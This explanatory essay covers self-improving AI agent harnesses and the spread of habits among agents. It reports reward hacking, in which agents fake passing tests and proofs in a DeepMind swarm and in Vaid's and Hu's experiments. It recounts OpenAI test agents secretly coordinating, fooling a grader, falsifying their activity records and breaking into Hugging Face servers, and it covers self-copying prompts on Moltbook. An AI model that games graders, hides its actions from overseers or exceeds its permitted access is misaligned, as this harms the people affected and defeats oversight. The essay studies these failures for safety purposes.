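GEPA and ACE report enough figures to roughly estimate the gain ratio m. Four successive prompts on the path to GEPA's best PUPA prompt scored 82.26, 90.99, 94.44 and 94.67. For ACE, one pass through the practice tasks gained 14.4 points, and up to four further passes brought the total gain to 17.0. If no later pass lowered the score, the second pass added at most 2.6 points.

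| Loop | Earlier gain | Next gain | Gain ratio m |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA on PUPA, first to second revision | 8.73 | 3.45 | 0.40 |
| GEPA on PUPA, second to third revision | 3.45 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| ACE on AppWorld, first to second pass | 14.4 | at most 2.6 | at most 0.18 |

All three ratios are well below 1. The maximum score of 100 would by itself make gains shrink somewhat, but it probably doesn't explain all of the shrinkage. On PUPA, GEPA's first revision closed 49 per cent of the remaining gap to 100, the second 38 per cent and the third only 4 per cent. ACE was still far from 100 when its gains shrank.

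However, the table covers only one line of prompts and one set of practice tasks. ACE's later passes repeated tasks the agent had already seen, so there may have been little left to learn from them. New tasks could have produced larger gains with the same weights. The search method also matters. Always revising GEPA's best prompt made progress stop early, while a broader search with the same model kept making progress.

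The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to summarise in one ratio because its best score stays level between discoveries, and dividing by a gain of zero is undefined. Comparing it with the fixed improver is more useful. Zhang and colleagues report that the fixed improver's gains tapered off quickly, while the self-improving version kept progressing. Feeding gains back into the improver seems to have slowed the decline in m. The reported scores don't show m staying above 1, and the researchers leave open whether a longer run would have continued to improve.

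### Do fixed weights set a ceiling?

The sceptics' first premise was that better instructions can only draw out abilities the model already has. The Darwin Gödel Machine group accepts a version of this and describes its system as inherently limited by the underlying model. The usual reply is that better harnesses have produced large gains with unchanged models, such as the rise from 20 to 50 per cent.

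Both positions fit the results when the group ran other models in the code that had evolved on SWE-bench. On 200 problems, o3-mini rose from 23.0 to 33.0 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent. The model clearly affected how much the harness could achieve, but ranking the two models by their starting scores would have put them in the wrong order. If there is a ceiling, testing with a crude harness may reveal little about how high it is.

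Some harness changes may only fix one model's habits. The code that evolved with o3-mini attempting the Polyglot tasks barely helped other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 32.0 to 33.3 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6 to 36.8.

The premise also leaves out information that enters from outside the model. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs for a new type of AMD chip, and its programs used an average of 4.25 per cent of the chip's vector-processing capacity. The researchers then had the agent's prompt revised, using feedback that could include passages from technical manuals relevant to the agent's errors. A single prompt from that process raised average use to 26.85 per cent, without the agent consulting the manuals as it worked. This shows that text can supply knowledge that the model was not using and may never have had. The researchers revised and scored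 the prompt on the same tasks, so the result doesn't show how well the prompt would work on new ones.

Prompts that carry such knowledge can also help models other than the one they were developed with. Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's score across the six tasks by 9.00 points, about three-quarters of the gain from prompts developed with GPT-4.1 mini itself.

Changing a model's weights doesn't always improve it more than rewriting its instructions. Agrawal and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B's weights, using 24,000 attempts per task. This raised its average score by 3.68 points, while GEPA raised it by 9.62. Training did better on competition mathematics, reaching 38 per cent against GEPA's 32. They used a light form of training, so a larger effort might have done better on the other tasks too.

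Extra computing power accounts for another part of the gains. An agent that makes several attempts and picks the best can solve more problems with the same weights, but each attempt uses more computing power. An agent that can write any program has, in principle, no fixed limit on what it can compute, but the model still has to come up with a useful program and recognise that it works. Fixed weights therefore limit these loops, though it is too strong to say that instructions can only draw out existing abilities. Some systems, such as *SIA* (2026), already combine harness changes with updates to the weights.

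### Why the grader matters

The loop selects for good work only if the score rewards it. Agrawal and colleagues demonstrated this by reversing the reward, so that GEPA searched for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics while still describing the task correctly. GEPA found one that added irrelevant facts, including that honey never spoils, and the share of correct answers fell from 76 to 10 per cent. Most responses ended with the answer placeholder copied from the instructions instead of an answer. Someone skimming that prompt might find it odd but harmless.

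A small flaw in the grader can also distort the result by accident. The best Polyglot agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 24 points on the 50 tasks that guided its evolution, but 16.5 on the full benchmark. A program that keeps the best of many candidates will tend to keep some that were lucky on the tasks used to select them, or that suit those tasks unusually well.

Reward hacking is a worse failure, in which an agent passes by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task. Suppose a coding agent finds that deleting a failing test counts as passing it. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring version will keep that trick, and later versions will start from it. The reported score may then rise steadily while the software gets worse, and a gain ratio calculated from those scores would measure growth in cheating.

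Several designs try to keep the grader out of the agent's reach. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, the AIDE² system accepts a self-rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. *Self-Harness* checks each change on tasks the agent used for revision and on tasks held back from it. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends placing graders, audit logs and permission limits outside the code that the agent can change. Otherwise, the agent's simplest way to improve its score may be to edit the program that calculates it.

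Agents can outgrow a fixed grader or learn its quirks. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves a reviewing agent alongside the coding agent. The reviewer gives an early assessment of each task, but the full Polyglot tests still follow. Researchers are also looking for loops that need no evaluation step, the subject of *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026).

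Without reliable feedback, ACE can do worse than the unaided model. On the financial labelling task, the unaided model scored 70.7 per cent. When ACE updated its file during the work and received the correct answers afterwards, the score rose to 76.7 per cent. Without those answers, it fell to 67.3 per cent because mistaken lessons entered the file and stayed there. On a second financial task, which involved calculations, ACE improved the score by 11 points even without the answers.

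Agents in open conversation often revise their instructions without any check that would reject a bad change. An OpenClaw agent can record a lesson in its instruction file without testing whether the lesson helps, and a reply from another agent is a poor substitute for a test. The Moltbook agent that began inserting *ikhlas* everywhere had gone through a revision with nothing to reject the change. Such a file can keep changing for months without improving. If the agent rewrites the whole file each time, one bad summary can erase everything useful in it.

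But agents in a conversation can get feedback without a formal grader. On AppWorld, ACE gained 14.8 points without being given any correct answers, because the agent could see whether its code ran or failed. An agent that learns from a forum how to operate a phone can likewise check whether the right app opens, but it has no similar way to check a theory of machine consciousness. If self-revision takes hold among agents on a forum, it is therefore more likely to start with practical skills than with the conversations that attracted most of the attention.

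## How instructions and habits pass from one agent to another

When an agent improves its own instruction file, other agents benefit only after they read about the change and adopt it. Bad habits spread the same way. Much of the recent research concerns cheating, where researchers can check fairly reliably whether an agent did the task or exploited the grader. A useful method or a malicious instruction would have to spread the same way, so the results are relevant to those too.

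### The steps of transmission

One agent writes something where others can find it, and another agent reads it. The second agent may treat the text as information about what works, as permission to do the same, or as a command. It then acts on the text and leaves a copy or a variant for the next agent to read.

The reproduction number R depends on each of these steps. Suppose ten agents have access to a file, half of them open it, a fifth of those use the method they find there, and half of those record it where others will read it. R is 10 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the habit dies out. If the platform instead loads the file automatically for all ten agents, R doubles to 1, even though agents who read the method are no more likely to use it.

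A habit can pass between agents through text that isn't an instruction. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models until they cheated on programming tasks, then had them work with models without this training. The cheating spread through finished code, a shared record of earlier attempts, and plans in ordinary language. In the planning test, one of the cheating models wrote plans for other models to turn into code. It had learned to cheat only while writing code, but every model that received its plans cheated at least occasionally. Almost none cheated when the plans came from an honest model.

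Agents will also continue a course of action that they would rarely start. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* tested this by giving agents a harmful job that another model had begun and telling them to continue it. Across four model set-ups, agents did harm in 0 to 5 per cent of ordinary tasks and in 40 to 95 per cent of these half-finished ones. The rate for half-finished tasks was also 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when someone asked for the harm directly. The researchers inserted the harmful work themselves, so the test measures how often agents take it up and doesn't show that it would keep passing from agent to agent on its own.

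### A swarm runs out of problems

A Google DeepMind case study from September 2026, by Paglieri and colleagues, recorded all the steps in a single run. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers wanted to see how a large group of agents would collaborate. They asked 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a program check each proof. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and browse a shared library. Whenever the grader accepted a proof, the platform added the file to the library. The system prompt forbade any attempt to bypass verification, but only the grader enforced this.

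The run began at 11:18. By 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems, and one called prover-theta had found that the grader could be made to accept a trivial statement in place of the real conjecture. It saved this discovery in its memory. Other agents, looking through the library for good techniques, found the false proofs, worked out why they had passed, and wrote the method into their own reference files. In about 27 minutes the swarm had falsely "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

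Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that the researchers sorted the agents into four groups. Exploiters (9 per cent) ignored the rule. Converts (5 per cent) hesitated and then cheated. Whistleblowers (24 per cent) refused to cheat and raised the alarm. The remaining 62 per cent noticed nothing and kept working on hard proofs until there were no problems left.

The 27 minutes therefore measure how long the problems lasted, not how fast the habit spread. Fourteen agents produced a false proof every 48 seconds on average. If all the cheating came from prover-theta's discovery, the number of cheating agents doubled about every seven minutes, but the run ended before anyone could see whether the doubling would continue. Of the 38 agents that took a side, 24 objected and 14 cheated. A minority was enough to finish the problem set because each problem closed to the other agents once one agent's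 solution was accepted.

That rule also helped turn honest agents into cheats. Clark reports that honest agents gave up after cheats repeatedly beat them to problems with a fraction of the effort. Others saw false proofs enter the library without any penalty, and one concluded that the threat in its prompt "now appears to be a bluff". Accepting the false proofs exposed the method to every agent that read the library and suggested that using it was safe. The Next Web adds that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it wasn't a single accident. However, a case study can't separate the effect of seeing the method from the effect of seeing it succeed.

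### What an accepted cheat changes

Controlled experiments can separate the two. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session in each round as one agent. Vaid, of Harvard Business School, fixed the designs and main analyses in advance. About four-fifths of the agents ran one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The paper is a November 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

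Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Agents were told not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain why if they could not complete the task. Making the faulty test pass counted as cheating.

Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. Agents in teams could open a record of the code their teammates submitted in the previous round, with each entry labelled "accepted" or "rejected" depending on whether it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those whose record contained only honest work.

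Vaid then varied the number of accepted cheats in the record and repeated the test on other models:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Most of the increase comes with the first cheat, so a system that catches nine cheats in ten may still allow most of the increase by missing one.

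The 44 per cent in the first row shows that agents can also start cheating without an example. In the first round of the team experiment, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of agents cheated. The cause was one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions omitted it. An operator could easily write such a sentence intending only to describe the system.

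This supports Vaid's main explanation, that agents treat acceptance as permission. So does an experiment in which some agents found a note after the record saying that an audit had overturned the approval. Of those agents, 68 per cent copied the cheat, compared with 96 per cent of agents who saw no note. But 68 per cent is still a majority, and agents in another experiment copied an accepted cheat almost as often without the labels (74 of 84) as with them (81 of 84). The cheat also gave agents information, because the teammate's code showed them a way to pass a faulty test that every correct solution failed.

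Cheating can spread between agents even when a reviewer catches it. Vaid had an AI reviewer read the submissions, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that read it went on to cheat. Vaid leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread, which would be more useful to know than whether a reviewer can be made slightly more accurate.

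### Does the habit outlast the task?

A habit can build up over many rounds only if it outlasts the task. To test whether cheating carries over, Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Of those who had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the gap almost closed, to 39 against 32 per cent.

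The habit lasted mainly in the conversation text, and little of it reached the notes, so starting new sessions often should help operators limit it. This may not work for agents that keep detailed memory files, since prover-theta in the DeepMind run deliberately saved its method for later use.

### Which models copy

In all 84 of Vaid's trials where Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat, whereas every OpenAI model tested cheated more after seeing one. This result doesn't justify ranking the companies, because Hu and colleagues found nearly the reverse with slightly older models. After seeing code from one of their cheating models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 52 to 85 per cent of its submissions, depending on how many examples it saw, while GPT-5.5 cheated in under 1 per cent.

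Even the low figure for GPT-5.5 depended on the test. When Hu and colleagues showed failed models the error report and let them try again, GPT-5.5 cheated in up to 25 per cent of those cases when given examples from the same source. An agent that ignores a bad example while its own approach is working may follow it once that approach fails.

A mixture of models can still slow the spread of a habit. Suppose that, in a population where every agent can copy, each agent with the habit passes it to 1.4 others on average (R = 1.4). If contacts are random, replacing 29 per cent of the population with agents that never copy brings R down to about 1. This calculation assumes that the resistant agents keep resisting every variant of the habit, which no experiment has established.

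### How much of the growth is copying?

Vaid's largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code, which left 191 live agents in each network. On the first of two problems, with the honest agents silent, the share of live agents who cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. The average growth per round was

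(30 ÷ 11)^(1/3) ≈ 1.4

Agents saw only the previous round's code, so each cheat could influence others for only one round. If copying caused all the growth, each cheat led to an average of about 1.4 cheats in the next round (R ≈ 1.4), enough for the habit to sustain itself.

However, 11 per cent of 191 is about 21 agents, and the planted cheat had only six neighbours, so at least 15 of the 21 must have started cheating without having seen a cheat. Seeing honest teammates fail may have made the test look impossible to pass fairly. In another of Vaid's experiments, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none who saw an empty record.

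If this kept happening, R could have been well below 1. Suppose that 11 per cent of agents start cheating independently in every round, and that each cheat leads to another 0.75 in the next round. The share after four rounds is then

11 × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³) ≈ 30 per cent

The two explanations give the same first and last figures but imply different futures:

| Round after the planted cheat | Copying only, R = 1.4 | 11% independent each round, R = 0.75 |
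|---|---|---|
| First | 11% | 11% |
| Second | 15% | 19% |
| Third | 22% | 25% |
| Fourth | 30% | 30% |
| Later | Grows until few agents are left to convert | Levels off near 44% |

Both columns are simplified because they ignore cases where several neighbours influence the same agent, but they show that growth of 1.4 per round doesn't establish that R is above 1. Running networks with the same honest agents but no planted cheat would give a direct estimate of the independent share.

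Vaid also reports that 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 per cent of the rest. The 2 per cent is presumably an average that includes quieter rounds or networks, because at least 15 of the roughly 185 agents without a cheating neighbour (8 per cent) cheated in the first round on the first problem. If so, the comparison overstates the contrast. The team experiments are better evidence of copying, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw.

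On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, although those networks also contained a planted cheat and had the same model and layout. Whatever R was on the first problem, it therefore depended on both the agents and the problem.

### Hard problems and better excuses

Hu and colleagues offer a reason why the problem matters so much. They consider a chain in which each agent sees a few solutions that passed the grader, writes its own, and hands on whatever passes. While cheats are rare,

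R = k × θ ÷ u

where k is the number of example solutions each agent sees, θ is the chance that it adopts the cheat when exactly one example contains it, and u is the chance that it succeeds at the task when no example does. Success appears below the line because honest solutions that pass also go to the next agent and dilute the cheats.

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, R is 0.63 if agents succeed 80 per cent of the time, and the cheat disappears. If the tasks are harder and agents succeed only 25 per cent of the time, R is 2. The agents are equally willing to cheat in both cases, but they see less honest work when the tasks are hard.

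The experiments broadly followed this pattern. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats from one agent to the next. On tasks that a model solved no more than half the time, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheat was gone. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one kind of cheat became more common along the chain, and the estimated R was above 1 when the shared code included comments justifying the cheat.

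As the agents passed the code on, those comments became more frequent and more persuasive, and the code influenced other models more than the original had. When Llama-3.3-70B could retry after a failure, it cheated in less than 1 per cent of cases with the original examples, and in 8 to 38 per cent with examples from the sixth agent in a Gemini chain. Selection is a likely explanation, because code that fails to persuade the next agent is copied less often.

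Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a self-reinforcing loop, because R rose as the habit passed between agents. However, the excuse improved while the agents got no better at programming. The effect also depended on hard tasks, a grader that accepted cheats, and one model's chains.

### Instructions on Moltbook

In laboratory chains each agent always reads what the last one wrote, whereas a post on Moltbook might go unread. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 accounts. They classed 18.4 per cent of the posts as likely to prompt action because these contained words such as "run", "must" or "how to". Replies to these posts were more likely to urge caution than replies to other posts, although most replies to both groups were neutral.

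The 18.4 per cent figure is based only on wording, so a post saying that agents must think about memory would count. Manik and Wang had no data on whether any agent carried out an instruction. Cautionary replies can have reached only a small share of posts. There was about one comment for every seven posts in this data, so at least 85 per cent of posts received none. The study shows that agents sometimes challenge instructions in public, but it can't show whether the challenges changed what anyone did.

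Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, looked for evidence that agents on Moltbook passed instructions along. They found about 2,000 posts up to mid-March 2026, from roughly 400 authors, that tried to get readers to spread something further. Some agents did repost, but in the most prominent case, seven accounts posting at the same regular intervals produced most of the messages, and the other reposts ended soon after those accounts stopped. Crustafarianism, the site's invented religion, lasted slightly longer without its main promoter, but agents' owners who took an interest in it may have helped. This looks like an outside source sustaining a habit whose R is well below 1.

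The same researchers tested self-copying prompts, meaning text that includes a request to pass it on, under more favourable conditions. Some survived ten exchanges between agents, but often lost much of their original message. Harmful prompts generally spread less well than harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so general ability was a poor guide to susceptibility. Agents with work to do often failed to pass the prompt on. In a simulated social network, text alone failed to spread, partly because agents trusted posts less than direct messages. A short warning in the instruction file gave near-total protection, and none of more than 150 attempts to overcome it produced a prompt that got past the first agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited, and say larger and longer-lived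 networks could change this.

### Warnings as a brake

That warning came from the researchers, but agents can also warn one another. In one of Vaid's experiments, a teammate's unlabelled cheat led 54 of 84 agents to cheat. After an honest agent posted a message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule, 18 of 84 cheated. A second warning can prevent most of the remaining cheating. With six teammates in the record and one of them cheating, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two.

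The effect of a warning depends heavily on when it arrives and where it appears. After the same warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82 per cent did if the record showed it as accepted. In another test, an honest agent left a note in the record explaining why it had stopped work, but the note made almost no difference to copying. An agent that sees a warning after the grader has approved the cheat has to weigh it against what looks like an official decision.

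This partly explains why the DeepMind whistleblowers failed to stop the cheating, which continued until the problems ran out even though a quarter of the swarm objected. One whistleblower, prover-beta, audited the library and messaged three other agents. Prover-rho confirmed the flaw, declined to use it and posted a public warning. By then the grader was already accepting the false proofs. Clark also reports that nobody was monitoring the feedback channel during the run, and that the agents had no way to dispute a proof or remove it from the library.

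In Vaid's networks, where no label marked the cheats as accepted, warnings worked much better. After three rounds, 12 per cent of agents were cheating when the planted honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30 per cent when the honest agents stayed silent. If cheating still arose independently in 11 per cent of agents each round, R fell from 0.75 to below 0.1. The warnings may also have reduced the independent cheating, in which case R fell less.

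In the DeepMind run, Prover-theta found the flaw alone and could have kept using it, but many of the other agents learned the method from the library. The Next Web therefore goes too far in concluding that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating. It is right that doing so would have removed the audit, since the whistleblowers could inspect the false proofs only because the library was open to them. Closing every channel may not be possible anyway, given that OpenAI's agents set up an unsanctioned message board before the Hugging Face break-in.

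A more promising approach is to change what the channel carries and when. In the DeepMind run, the library distributed each false proof automatically, while warnings reached other agents only if they read a board or a private message. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, letting warnings reach the team before acceptance, and giving honest agents a way to reverse it. Requiring hidden tests would also keep many cheats from gaining the approval that makes them so persuasive.

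Checks of this kind can also reject legitimate work. Hu and colleagues tested separate AI reviewers that could block a submission. Several let through few or no cheats, but even those rejected some genuine solutions. Peer warnings could similarly lead agents to abandon sound methods. The warnings in Vaid's experiments were true, but an agent that heeds every warning would also heed mistaken ones.

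A warning given to one agent can spread to others through the same channel as the prompt it guards against. In many of the self-copying tests, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that an agent with the warning in its instructions refused the prompt and persuaded the other agent to delete it and be suspicious of similar requests. Nobody has yet measured the warning's reproduction number, which is the average number of other agents each warned agent passes it to.

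## What a linked group of agents can do that one cannot

Agents that read one another's work can copy it, but they can also divide a large job between them, and one agent can finish what another began. An unusually well-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, by agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the research organisation METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, reconstructed the events of 8 to 13 July from the agents' messages and transcripts. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day as their investigation.

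### From one request to 700 attackers

From 7 July, OpenAI staff launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks. Some agents had budgets large enough to run for days. In each task, an agent has to exploit a known flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of text, the "flag". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for abilities including persistence and working with other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this model ran about 95 per cent of the agents involved and that GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest. OpenAI had reduced both models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

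ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw can't yield the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22 per cent, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed with one another. If OpenAI was counting distinct tasks, agents discussed at most about 15 of the 700 that some model had solved. Agents with a workable task apparently had little reason to ask for help.

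OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but they all fetched software packages from the same internal service. Some agents noticed traces of the others there, and by 17:00 UTC on 8 July a few were leaving messages. At about 23:00, an agent that had named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task started what became the main message board. In its first message, it asked for ideas on a task it had concluded was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

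Within hours the agents had found a way to work out the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they thought these flags were useless, because they had inferred from the ExploitGym paper that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. Most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack went into trying to fool this grader. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI was running no such check, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags they had.

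The attack grew out of that effort. Agents hoped Hugging Face held records of other test runs that would reveal how the grader worked. On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 asked the board whether anyone could log in to the site. A day later, the agent 38148c found working credentials and posted them. Early on 11 July, the same agent read data from Hugging Face's servers, and another agent reproduced the method and shared it. That afternoon, a third agent, JAN183411, ran its own commands on a server. At each stage, agents got past barriers by exploiting software flaws and leaked passwords, and some falsified small parts of their own activity records.

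By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The attackers controlled part of one server at first and gained administrative access across several computing clusters in under 13 hours. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, a week before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

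### How the agents pooled their work

Tens of thousands of agents working separately would also have tried many approaches, but the board let each agent start from what the others had found. PHASEONE10841 asked for credentials but did not find them. Agent 38148c found them, but a different agent was the first to run commands on the servers. During the attack, agents specialised in separate "lanes", and coordinators such as JAN183411 directed others to the lanes that needed work.

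The most active early coordinator arrived about ten hours after the main board opened. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget, so PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The coordinator chose to delegate and sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received work that originated with the coordinator. Because the sample is small, the share among all agents could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 50 per cent.

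Nobody had put the successor in charge, and the agents had to invent rules for sharing equipment, using words such as "owner", "HOLD" and "VETO". One team had agreed that only agent B would write to a certain shared file. When the file disappeared and B stopped replying, agent D looked up how the team had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown and restored the file after nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D. The same rules worked badly in other cases. One agent announced a riskier action, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD.

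#### Results that outlived a run

An agent normally loses what it has learned when its run ends. Findings posted on the board remained available to agents still running and to those that had not yet started. Between 7 and 13 July the agents shared at least 5,161 files, many of them bundles of code. Technical resets sometimes returned an agent to an earlier state and erased its recent memory, but its posts survived. One agent found messages it had written but did not remember sending.

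Posting a discovery was not enough to make others use it. At least three agents seem to have found a way to falsify their records before another agent found the method that spread. One of the three stopped running about 22 seconds after it succeeded. The agent whose method spread had posted ready-to-use code with instructions, and Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the other two had done the same. They suggest this may be why those two methods didn't spread, but note that their estimated times may be wrong.

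The clearest case of something a lone agent could not do involved the grader. Grading started only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running, so no agent could observe the grading and use what it learned. Agent 49903 realised that an agent could arrange for observations to reach the board after it had stopped. Many attempts failed, but on 11 July an agent that had received technical help from about half a dozen others sent back part of the information the group wanted.

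#### Agents that risked their own task

Some experiments were likely to crash the agent that ran them. Suppose an agent has a 5 per cent chance of passing its task, and an experiment that would crash it has a 2 per cent chance of finding a method that would let 300 other agents pass. An agent working alone would lose its 5 per cent chance and gain nothing, because it would crash before it could use the result. The group would lose 0.05 expected passes and gain 0.02 × 300 = 6.

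Wijk and colleagues found several agents that accepted such risks. Agent 53927 agreed to try an action that might permanently crash its machine, and it never reported back. Over the next ten minutes the others grew worried, concluded that the loss was permanent and told everyone not to repeat the test. The successor also told long-running agents to recruit volunteers that had little budget left. KAM1196A promised to run one of these tests, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that its own score was already lost and that the result would "save hundreds". KAM1196A's reasoning suggests that it went ahead, but the investigators could not confirm this.

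Many volunteers had little to lose because they had seen a flag by illegitimate means and believed the grader would fail them whatever they did next. Agent 49903, which had proposed the reporting scheme, removed its own reporting program minutes before submitting because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the benefit to others.

Most agents also had reasons of their own to join the attack. An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing for several motives per agent. It found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other runs, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the collective. It classified the grader as the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30. OpenAI's account differs in emphasis, describing the agents mainly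 as looking for solutions. In either case, the agents wanted much the same thing, and most did not have to sacrifice much to cooperate.

#### Little resistance from within

OpenAI's agents resisted much less than those in the Google DeepMind run, although their instructions told them to use only the specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised the attack was out of scope but rarely stopped because of it. One gave its reason for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". This fits Vaid's finding that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, although no grader had accepted anything on this board.

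A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did so. The agents did sometimes restrain each other. One agent that had gained access to an email account considered writing to a researcher to ask for a private dataset, and it asked the board for consent. Agent 38148c, which had found the Hugging Face credentials and would soon break into the company's servers, vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped it.

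### What the agents started and what people supplied

The board grew quickly by itself at first, from one agent to 53 in three hours, doubling about every half hour. Three hours later it had 76 agents, a doubling time of nearly six hours. Messages per hour also fell, from about 400 to 255. Nobody had intervened, so perhaps most of the agents likely to find the board had already done so.

Much of the later growth came from further batches of agents that OpenAI's staff launched on 10 and 11 July, many of which found the board and joined. The total of 1,200 therefore can't be used to estimate the reproduction number R. Even the early figures are hard to interpret, because agents could find the board while searching the package service for other reasons, without another agent directing them to it.

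The switch to attacking Hugging Face was closer to spread within the group. After agents learned on 11 July that they could read data from the company's servers, participation rose from about 20 per cent of the agents on the board to over 90 per cent. Wijk and colleagues give the higher figure for 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours. In a group of that size, the rise would be from about 107 agents to 480. That is just over two doublings, and it would leave few agents to recruit. One post could reach every reader, so the habit did not have to pass from one agent to the next.

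The agents' tools also improved. The first widely shared tool for falsifying records appeared at about 17:00 on 9 July. A more capable version followed 33 hours later, and another about six and a half hours after that. A fourth agent produced an alternative within the next hour and a half. The shrinking intervals may not show acceleration, because new batches of agents were arriving over the same period and several agents may have been working on the problem in parallel from the start. The gain ratio m can't be calculated because there is no common measure of how much better each version was. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts show successful use of such a tool, always in small tests as far as the investigators could see.

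Training had also unintentionally encouraged this cooperation. OpenAI says its agents had been leaving one another messages during training since May. It thinks this began because the models had learned to work together through an official collaboration tool and then did the same without it. Training reinforced the habit. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

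On 6 July OpenAI replaced the package service with a fresh copy, which erased an earlier message board, but two days later agents had built new ones. The habit could return because training had put it into the model's weights, so new agents did not need to read old posts to acquire it.

| What happened | The agents' part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| The main board went from 1 agent to 53 in three hours | They found it, posted requests and answered them | OpenAI ran the agents in parallel, on a shared service, with many impossible tasks |
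| The total reached about 1,200 | New agents joined and used the existing tools | Staff launched more batches on 10 and 11 July |
| Most agents on the board joined the attack | They shared the method and recruited one another | OpenAI gave some agents budgets that lasted for days |
| Activity fell on 12 July | The remaining agents continued at a lower level | Many runs ended together, for unknown reasons |

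The collapse began at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Agents from two batches with different starting times stopped together, and none seems to have expected it, so Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended the runs. If OpenAI's systems stopped the agents, it was not in response to the attack, because the company had not yet noticed it.

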